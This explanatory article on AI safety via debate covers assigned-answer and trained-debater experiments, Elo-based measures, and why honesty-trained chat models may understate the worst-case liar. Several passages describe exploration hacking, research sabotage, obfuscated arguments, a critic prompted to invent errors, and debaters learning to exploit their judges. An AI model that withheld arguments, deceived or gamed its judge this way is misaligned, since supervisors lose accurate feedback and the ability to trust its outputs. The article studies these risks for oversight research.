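# Prompted and trained debaters, and the problem of arguing an assigned false answer

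## How an assigned-answer debate works

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which of them is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018 as a way to train models. A model would take part in many debates, receive a reward for winning, and so learn to argue in whatever way wins. They hoped that honesty would win, because a debater who lies faces an equally capable opponent who gains by exposing the lie. Researchers class debate as a form of scalable oversight, which aims to keep human feedback accurate once AI systems can do things that the people giving the feedback cannot.

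Most of the experiments prompt models to debate rather than training them to do it. The experimenter takes an ordinary chat model, which its developer has already trained to be honest, and instructs two copies of it to argue, assigning each an answer to defend. Only one answer is true, so one copy has to defend a false one. If that copy argues weakly or concedes the other side's main point, and the judge then picks the true answer, the result is hard to interpret. Debate may have worked because the truth was easier to defend, or honesty training may have kept the copy with the false answer from arguing as well as it could. In the second case, the result is poor evidence about models that have learned to win from either side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that debaters often conceded when they were assigned the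 wrong answer.

### One question about a story

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about a science-fiction story, over the question "Why is the family travelling together?" One debater has to convince a judge who has not read the story that the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other has to argue that they are travelling to make money. The missionary side quotes Reba, who looks forward to a good-sized community and as many babies as they want. The money side quotes Grampa, who boasts of the hundred million dollars that the rest of the family are waiting to inherit. In the second round, the money side argues that Reba was talking about having children, and the missionary side argues that Grampa was airing a private grievance.

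Each debate uses a question from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts, following the method of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They chose stories averaging about 6,300 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Because the stories are fiction, a judge can almost never guess the answer from general knowledge. They used only a hard subset of questions, which most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all annotators got right with unlimited time. Each question has four options, and the debate uses the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong option that annotators most often picked as the most tempting.

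The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. In the 2023 study, limits on quotation meant that each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. When Khan and colleagues replaced human debaters with models, they added a tool that compares every quotation with the text and marks it as verified only if it matches exactly. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. A debater therefore gains little by inventing a passage, though it can still pick passages selectively and misread them. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a check, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right.

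The debates run for three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds, and each has a scratchpad that nobody else reads. The judge then receives the transcript and picks an answer. Model judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, so the experimenters show the judge every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

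Researchers call this gap between the debaters and the judge information asymmetry. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents it as a proxy for a gap in expertise. Someone who has read the story stands in for the expert, a judge who has not stands in for the non-expert, and the experiment tests whether debate can raise the judge to the expert's level. The proxy is narrow because the debaters need not be cleverer than the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) kept some tasks of this kind but added others, in mathematics, logic and science, where everyone sees the same material and the judge is a less capable model.

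Michael and colleagues also tested whether having an opponent matters by removing one debater. In this setup, called consultancy, a single consultant argues for one of the two answers, and the judge may ask questions. The consultant has an even chance of being assigned the right answer and gets twice the length per turn, so that the judge reads about as much as in a debate. Studies with models usually run each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for each answer.

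A debate between copies of one model is self-play, and a debate between different models is cross-play. Khan and colleagues use cross-play to find out which models argue best and self-play to find out how well the judge does, because in self-play the two sides have the same ability and differ only in the answer they hold. The same ability does not guarantee the same willingness, however. Two copies of an honest chat model know the same things and write equally well, but one of them is working against its training. (Self-play is also the name of a training method, in which a model practises against copies of itself.)

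### Prompted or trained, assigned or chosen

A prompted debater is a model that has been told to debate but not trained on debates. A trained debater is a model that has been trained on debates to win more often, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An experimenter can assign either kind of debater a false answer or let it choose its own.

The most common design differs from the 2018 proposal in two ways. Its debaters are not trained to debate, and they are assigned their answers instead of choosing them. These differences are easy to confuse because they occur together, and either could explain a poor or suspiciously good result.

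Khan and colleagues' experiment is of this common kind. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned the answers, but they trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer the speeches that won over the judge, with examples from both sides of each question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, kept to prompting but let the models choose: a proposer writes its own solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model in both roles, as a writer of solutions to mathematics problems and as a critic of them. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's reward comes from another model's judgement.)

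| | Experimenter assigns the answers | Debaters choose what to argue |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompted debaters** | Khan and colleagues: chat models defend set answers about a story | Elasky and colleagues: a proposer solves a problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees |
| **Trained debaters** | Arnesen and colleagues: a model learns to win from both sides of story questions | Kenton and colleagues (2026): a model learns to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions |

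Some designs don't fit neatly into one category. In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced in their 2024 study, one debater defends the answer it would give on its own and the other is assigned the opposite answer. The critic in the 2026 training study is another mixed case. It has no assigned answer and can write any critique, but its reward is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the solver's reward, the share of the judge's votes that accept the solution. The critic therefore gains from a rejection even when the solution is correct. Best-of-N selection falls between prompting and training, because the experimenter samples several arguments and keeps the most persuasive one without changing the model.

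### Why experimenters assign the answers

An experimenter has to know when the judge is wrong, so the debate uses a dataset in which the correct answers are marked. The experimenter assigns the correct answer to one debater and a distractor to the other, which ensures that they disagree about a question the experimenter can score. If two copies of one model chose their own answers, they would often agree, and the judge would have nothing to decide.

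Assigning each debater a side does not always produce real disagreement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and assigned one a true statement and the other a false one. They also required each debater's arguments to follow from a broader stance on the topic, because they worried that models fine-tuned to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and put it in different words. For example, a debater with a false claim about American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s has to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed.

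Assigning answers also makes the scores easy to interpret. If every debate contains one true and one false answer, a judge who guesses scores 50%. A judge who believes every consultant also scores 50% if the consultants are wrong half the time, so Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer in exactly half of the cases, as did Arnesen and colleagues. When models write their own answers, this even split is lost. If a proposer is right on 70% of the questions, a judge who approves every answer is also right on 70%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers.

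The most ambitious reason for assigning a false answer is that it produces a misleading model on demand, and debate is meant for models that might mislead their supervisors. Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Michael and colleagues treat consultancy with assigned answers as the worst-case version of that process, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) adopted it for the same reason.

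This last argument is the weakest of them when the consultant or debater is an honest chat model. A model that had learned to mislead would try to convince the judge, but a chat model told to defend a false answer may argue for it only weakly. The 2024 study acknowledges that training for honesty may hamper whichever model has to argue the dishonest side. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a consultant to defend answers it would never give makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline for debate to beat. Both complaints can be right, though they have opposite effects on consultancy's score. Assigning false answers lowers the score, because a capable consultant free to choose its answer would usually be right more than half the time, but arguing for those answers weakly raises it, because fewer judges are persuaded.

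### What the studies measure

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measure it in self-play for debate, and for consultancy they average the run in which the consultant argues for the correct answer and the run in which it argues for the wrong one. They compare these results with the judge's accuracy when it sees only the question and when it has the full story, neither of which involves a debater. If the debater assigned the false answer argues reluctantly, judge accuracy in debate rises but the two comparison scores don't change, so debate appears to close more of the gap between them than it would with two willing debaters.

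A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks its answer, right or wrong. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the experimenters have each pair of debaters debate twice, swapping answers the second time, and then average the two results. Computing a win rate doesn't require an answer key, so it can serve as a training signal on questions whose answers are unknown.

To compare many debaters at once, researchers convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If *d* is one debater's rating minus its opponent's, the predicted probability that the debater wins is

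P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

Khan and colleagues also rate each model as two separate players, one that argues for correct answers and one that argues for wrong answers. The difference between the two ratings is the correct-side advantage. In self-play the two players debate each other, so *d* is the correct-side advantage and P is the judge accuracy that the ratings predict. Because the formula uses only this difference, lowering the wrong side's rating by 100 points has the same effect on predicted accuracy as raising the correct side's by 100.

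A hypothetical model has a correct-side advantage of 200 rating points, which gives a predicted judge accuracy of 76%. Part of this gap may be a truth advantage, the part that would remain if the model argued both sides with equal ability and effort. The rest is a false-side handicap, which arises because the model is unwilling to argue for answers it thinks are false, or has had little practice doing so. If the two parts are equal, removing the handicap lowers the judge's accuracy to 64%. If the handicap is the whole gap, removing it lowers accuracy to 50%, which means debate contributed nothing. The ratings are the same in every case, so other evidence is needed to estimate the split.

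Ratings that average over both sides are less affected by debaters' reluctance to argue for a false answer. Every debater argues for the false answer half the time, so a handicap they all share mostly cancels out. But if some models are more reluctant than others, the less reluctant ones will rank higher without being more skilled. Their false arguments would also fool the judge more often, so judge accuracy would fall as ratings rise.

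Proposer accuracy is the share of questions on which a proposer's own answer is correct. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, treats it as the final measure of success, ahead of judge accuracy, because the point of training is a better model. It cannot be measured in an assigned-side experiment, because the experimenter supplies the answers. A single prompted debate does not change it, because the proposer answers before the criticism begins. It changes only when the judge's verdicts are used for selection or training. A proposer that chooses its own answer never has to defend one it did not give, so the false-side handicap cannot arise in the usual way. It can still arise if the critic holds back from attacking a solution it believes is correct. Correct solutions then win more often, which makes the protocol look better than it would with a critic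 that attacked every solution.

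## What the theory requires of the debater on the false side

The theoretical case for debate concerns two debaters who each argue as well as they can. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game, in which one agent wins exactly when the other loses. Each agent states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. The agents learn by self-play, as the program AlphaZero learned Go.

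The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. They illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one of many possible lines of argument, which is good evidence only if each reply was the best one available. They make the same point about Go. An amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still estimate which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game, but this inference fails if one of them is not trying.

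The mathematical version of the argument has the same condition built into it. Suppose that Alice makes a statement *x* about a question *q*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge applies a quick test H, which equals 1 when Alice wins. Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that some statement *x* survives every possible reply *y*. Longer debates add more alternating steps. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single agent's answers can reach the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. When Alice is right, the symbol ∀ covers every lie that Bob could tell. An experiment with a prompted debater tries only the few lies that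 an honest chat model happens to write.

### Chosen answers and assigned liars

In the 2018 game the agents choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues discussed this under the heading "No one is forced to lie", and contrasted the game with legal argument and competitive debating. The benefits they saw were that nobody has to define in advance what fooling the judge would mean, and that the training does not explicitly reward deception. They considered rewarding both agents for honest behaviour, but kept the agents' interests opposed because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on lies that sounded consistent.

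Some later experiments include the adversary that this design leaves out. The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues includes instructions for a "misaligned" critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by inventing errors in correct solutions and explaining away real errors in wrong ones.

In their own experiments, Irving and colleagues also assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie. They expected training to end with two honest agents, but they included a liar because an honest agent that can beat any liar shows that honesty is the best strategy. For human debaters, they recommended choosing sides at random so that one person had to lie, because people might be inclined to tell the truth "in ways ML agents would not". Developers have since trained chat models to be honest, so the same inclination is now a concern with machines.

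Their main experiment had no such problem. It used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, both agents saw the whole image. Each committed to a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge identified 48.2% of the digits from random pixels, and the honest agent won 85.2% of the time.

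The liar in this experiment was about as strong as the experimenters could make it. A search procedure, rather than a trained model, chose each agent's moves after 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge. The liar tried all nine wrong digits for every image and won the image if any of them succeeded. The honest agent's 88.9% win rate is therefore close to a result against the best available lie, which is the kind of result the theory needs. But the game was very simple, and neither agent could misreport a pixel. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest agent's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

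The strong liar also exposed a weakness in the rules. It succeeded mostly by claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example by passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the agents could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest agent could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. A weaker liar, or one assigned a random wrong digit, would have exposed this weakness less often.

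### Debaters that have finished training

Irving and colleagues hoped that both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can improve its chance of winning by changing only its own strategy. They also hoped that self-play training would come close to such an equilibrium. A prompted chat model has not begun this training, so its debates show only how it argues at the start. If it argues badly for false answers, it loses debates it could have won, and training would reward any change that helped it win them.

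They were less sure about debaters that come close to equilibrium without reaching it. They hoped that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead, a hope they called "far from a solid argument". They also worried that training might cycle. Both agents would learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer met any, and then one would return to lying and win for a while. A debate against a reluctant chat model resembles the middle stage of this cycle. The truthful side can win without refuting much, so its wins are weak evidence that it could handle a determined liar.

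*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly why it matters to finish training. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe to use for a given purpose. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Debate training is meant to make the agent honest. The argument requires that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, and that the agent at that equilibrium is wrong on no more than a small fraction of questions. A policy is a model's complete way of playing across all debates, and two policies are in equilibrium when neither debater could get a higher reward with a different one. Prompting a model to debate shows how one policy performs, but not whether a better one was available.

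Buhl and colleagues identify exploration hacking as the main way training could fall short. A model that does this avoids trying some high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The safety case therefore needs "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters have not passed up large rewards in this way. Nobody yet knows how to obtain them, and Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can currently support a strong argument that a system is safe.

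An honest chat model can cause a similar problem without scheming. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If the model never writes a persuasive argument for a false answer, training may settle at what looks like an honest equilibrium, even though a better liar could still win. The honesty would come from the model's earlier training and could disappear if that training wore off. One test that Buhl and colleagues suggest for exploration hacking is to hold one debater fixed, train its opponent further, and see whether the fixed debater's reward falls. This test could be adapted by training only the debater with the false answer and measuring how far the judge's accuracy drops.

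### Lies that could survive training

Lying may still help a debater win when both debaters are fully trained. One reason is that a debater can know that an argument contains a false step without being able to find it. The 2018 paper gives an example in which the false step can be found in principle. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Bob can always find a half with a wrong count because the theory assumes he has unlimited computing power.

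*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a liar can use the same procedure against an opponent with limited computing power. Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know she is lying, because they can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime. Alice divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. To identify a false claim, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that efficiently for numbers of this kind. He has to guess an interval, and Alice's claim about the one he picks will usually be true.

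Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It appeared in earlier experiments with human debaters, although nobody had designed it. A chat model that is reluctant to defend false answers, or unpractised at it, may never produce one, so the absence of such arguments from prompted debates is weak evidence that trained debaters won't use them. Irving has complained that later experiments on scalable oversight, including those on debate, were too underpowered to detect the problem.

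Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, chooses an answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one claim to examine further and has to say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she earns a reward proportional to the size of his error; otherwise she earns none. Suppose one of her ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to at most about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

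They prove two results about this protocol. First, for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who can stop her from profiting, on average, from wrong answers. Second, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all of her own smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug is fairly stable, because flaws would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies before the majority changed. The protocol rejects true answers supported only by unstable arguments, which makes it less useful but doesn't let false answers through. A revision in July 2026 corrected a mistake in the definition of stability that had caused an error in the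 main theorem.

The first result applies to the most skilful liar as well as the most reluctant one, and it doesn't require either debater to defend an assigned false answer. It still assumes that Bob is well trained and that the human judge answers the last and smallest questions correctly.

Buhl and colleagues distinguish judges' random mistakes, which should cancel out over training, from systematic ones, which a debater can learn to exploit. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, show how systematic mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy, and argue that a protocol has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer the judge towards. Carro and colleagues concede that their own debates used fixed statements and measured only average performance.

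Assigned-side experiments in general have the same limitation, because the experimenter picks the false answer, and even a tempting distractor may not be the falsehood the particular judge is most likely to believe. The liar in the MNIST experiment could search for that falsehood, and it found the 8s and 9s.

Alerting judges to manipulation may not be enough to protect them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analyzes the reasons human judges gave for their verdicts. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, although the samples were small. Mentioning that an argument seemed designed to exploit a bias was not associated with accuracy.

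Carro and colleagues suggest that one of their results could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They had three copies of one model judge a debate and then discuss it. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 25.8% of cases and an incorrect one in 17.7%. This is weak evidence about debaters because the experimenters had induced the judges' beliefs, and the pattern reversed when the panels were diverse.

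### Why a false-side argument may be weak

The debater who says the family in the story is travelling to make money could lose badly for any of three reasons, and the judge's verdict would be the same in each case. The story may contain nothing that could persuade this judge once the other side has replied. It may contain a passage that would have persuaded the judge, but the debater missed it or used it clumsily. Or the debater may have found the passage but conceded because it believed the family were missionaries.

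A debater assigned the false answer may argue badly because no good argument exists, because it lacks skill, or because it is unwilling. Only the first has to persist after training. It is part of the truth advantage, and the 2018 claim about lying predicts it. The other two are part of the false-side handicap. Lack of skill should shrink with practice, and unwillingness should shrink as the model is rewarded for winning, unless it never tries the arguments that would win.

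A simple model shows how much depends on the split. It measures each effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge picks the true answer:

P(judge picks the truth) = s(t + h), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

*t* is the truth advantage, *h* is the false-side handicap, and *s* is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. The numbers below are hypothetical. In every row after the first, training has removed the handicap completely.

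| Illustrative case | Log-odds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted debaters, with t = 0.4 and h = 0.7 | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | 75% |
| Training removes the handicap and changes nothing else | 0.4 | 60% |
| Training also raises t to 1.6 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Training instead teaches the false side to exploit the judge, worth 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 45% |
| Training raises t to 1.6 and teaches the same exploits | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 73% |

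Practice could raise the truth advantage by helping the truthful side find better evidence and expose lies more clearly. The exploits are also realistic, since Kenton and colleagues found that a single model trained on an AI judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge. The truthful side can learn exploits too, so the 0.6 is the false side's net gain from them.

In the last row, accuracy is almost the same as in the prompted debate, but for entirely different reasons. If training raises the truth advantage by more than the handicap and the exploits combined, prompted debate understates the accuracy trained debaters would achieve. If the rise is smaller, prompted debate overstates that accuracy. The theory does not give a value for any of these quantities, so experiments have to determine the direction of the bias.

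## Experiments with people and prompted models defending assigned answers

An experimenter can pay human debaters to win with a false answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) did this in the first debate experiments on QuALITY stories, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, and found no benefit from debate. They hired 14 experienced writers and gave each a roughly even mix of correct and incorrect answers to defend. For each answer, a writer produced one short argument and picked up to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, whether or not it was true.

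The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the writers' quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not help further. Workers who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them.

The opposing arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. When judges had only the story and the quotations, they were right on 74.8% of questions, wrong on 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right on 72.2% and wrong on 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant.

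The second experiment paid writers a higher bonus for winning with the false answer, because that was harder. Two annotators who rated the quality of a sample of the arguments still gave higher scores on average to those for the correct answers. Given the bonus, it is unlikely that writers were simply unwilling to argue well for false answers. The stories probably offered less support for those answers, which would make the difference in quality part of the truth advantage. But the annotators were also checking whether the story allowed a better argument, so they may have marked down arguments they could see were wrong.

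### Practised debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues got a positive result a year later. Their judges could not look at the story. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Instead of receiving a bonus for winning, debaters competed on leaderboards, with a separate one for those who had the wrong answer. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Raising the judge's confidence in a false answer from 10% to 20% therefore added as much to the score as raising it from 40% to 80%, so a debater who expected to lose had a reason to keep arguing.

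Judges reached 84% accuracy in these debates and 74% in consultancies with the same kind of people. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, and having an opponent made such lies less successful. This is the best evidence from assigned-side experiments that the debater defending the true answer has an advantage even when the opponent is willing to lie.

The evidence is still limited. It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the researchers added consultancy partway through data collection. They acknowledge that debaters with false answers may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily. Truthful debaters could have done better too. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the truthful debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

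The results were different for GPT-4 in the same setting. Human judges reached 78% accuracy in its debates and 80% in its consultancies, which is not a significant difference. In the consultancies, judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, an unusual pattern. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough to give itself away, but had no equally clear way to show when it was being honest. They attribute the bad lying partly to training for helpfulness and honesty, and add that better prompts might have made it lie more convincingly.

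GPT-4 was particularly weak when defending false answers, but it also debated poorly on both sides. Of the material it quoted, 35% repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated how well it responded to its opponent's arguments at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for people.

### Prompted models in 2023 and 2024

Khan and colleagues got debate between models to work on the same kind of question. Their debaters were models from 2023, mostly GPT-4 Turbo, and the debaters in the next study were models from early 2024. All are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

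In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo argued both sides, and each debater submitted the most persuasive of 16 sampled arguments. Debate led to 76% accuracy for model judges and 88% for human judges. Consultancy led to 54% for model judges and 78% for human judges, and judges who saw only the question and the two answers scored 48% and 60%. A model judge with the full story scored about 92%, so for model judges, debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between seeing only the question and answers and reading the story.

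The debater with the correct answer again argued much worse than it could have, in ways that training could correct. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that led a human judge to a wrong verdict. In 67% of the debates among these transcripts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% it had not responded adequately to its opponent.

They also tested the separate effects of quotations and arguments. Judges did best when debaters could only quote the story, much worse when debaters could also argue, and worst when debaters could argue but not quote. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with human writers. On these stories, much of the advantage of defending the correct answer seems to come from the text, which contains better quotations for that answer. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see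 the passage, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding evidence rather than by helping the judge check claims.

Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely in 2024. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, assigned the answers, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro the debater on both sides. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Whether it beat a judge working alone depended on the type of task:

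- On three tasks where only the debaters could see an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All judges still did better when they could read the article themselves.
- On five text tasks where everyone saw the same material, including mathematics and logic, debate slightly helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without it.
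- On one task with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

The false answers in this study were easier to argue against in one respect, because Kenton and colleagues generally picked a wrong option at random, while Khan and colleagues used the wrong option that readers had found most tempting. This should increase the advantage of the debater defending the correct answer, so the mixed results are harder to attribute to unusually persuasive false answers.

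Rebuttal, which the theory relies on to expose lies, added little in debates between prompted models. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect in the 2024 study. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became much less accurate as debates went on. There was more evidence that rebuttal mattered in human debates. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training might teach models to use later rounds better.

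### Newer debaters and judges with false beliefs

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used copies of a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debaters. They too defended assigned answers, this time about scientific and technological developments. Judges answered each question before and after reading the debate, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic.

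Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, so the comparison probably overstates debate's advantage. Still, the result adds to earlier findings, because these judges evaluated general factual claims, while most of the earlier gains came on questions where the judge depended on hidden text.

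Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

All these judges saw the same debaters, so the different outcomes reflect how the judges handled the arguments. The outcomes also show that a judge can be inaccurate even when debaters argue less effectively for the false side. Opus 4.5 may well be less effective when defending statements it thinks are false, but a small model still judged less accurately with its debates than with no debate. Carro and colleagues' rule about broad stances keeps the two sides' positions distinct, but it doesn't measure how hard the model tried on the false side.

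### Ratings for each side

Self-play accuracy combines both sides' performance in one number. To compare the sides, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with 20 debaters, built from four models and various methods for selecting or revising arguments. Debaters earned higher Elo ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. In self-play on new questions, judges were more accurate with the higher-rated debaters.

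Khan and colleagues see this as weak evidence for the 2018 proposal, since debaters that were better at winning were relatively better at winning with the truth. But the result may also reflect honesty training, because the base model had the largest effect on the ratings, and base models differ in their honesty training as well as their skill. A stronger model might have a larger advantage when arguing for the truth because it finds better evidence, or because it is more reluctant to argue for a falsehood. Only the first explanation would be encouraging for training.

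Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis with five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's overall rating on tasks with a hidden article, but there was no clear trend on the other text tasks. Judge accuracy rose only a little with debater strength, and less consistently than in the earlier study.

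Two features of this second analysis limit what it shows about debate. It used only opening arguments, which debaters wrote without seeing their opponent's, so none of the advantage could have come from refuting a lie. Also, on tasks without hidden material, the judge could often work out the answer alone. A judge who would be right 80% of the time without a debate gives the correct side a head start of about 240 Elo points. The correct side had no such head start on QuALITY, where a model judge without the story scored 48%, so nearly all of the advantage there had to come from the debaters' evidence and arguments.

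### When the stronger debater has the false answer

In cross-play, one debater may be stronger than the other. Let *g* be the gap between their overall ratings, where a debater's overall rating is the midpoint of its ratings on the two sides, and let *a* be the average of their correct-side advantages. When the stronger debater has the true answer, its rating on that side is *a* + *g* points higher than its opponent's rating on the false side. When the weaker debater has the true answer, the difference is only *a* − *g*.

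For example, two hypothetical debaters are 150 points apart and have an average correct-side advantage of 70 points. By the Elo formula, the judge picks the correct answer 78% of the time when the stronger debater defends it, but only 39% of the time when the weaker one does. The weaker debater wins more often than not when defending the correct answer only if the correct-side advantage is larger than the gap in strength, *g*. In self-play *g* is zero, so any positive advantage is enough.

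Running both assignments separates the two quantities. The average of the truth's two leads is *a*, and half the difference between them is *g*. But *a* still includes any reluctance to defend false answers. If the stronger model is also more reluctant to defend them, the truth will seem better protected against strong opponents than it is. Training could remove the protection this reluctance gives without making the model more capable in general.

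*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also measures Elo gaps in debate, but between the judge and the debaters. It treats debate as a game that the judge wins by finding the correct side, and compares performance in that game with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chat models. Better models made better judges on three of four datasets. The debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat as their general ability rose. The researchers expected this because debaters compete against each other, so their gains can cancel out when both get stronger. The flat ratings therefore don't show how a judge would do if only the debater arguing for the false answer improved.

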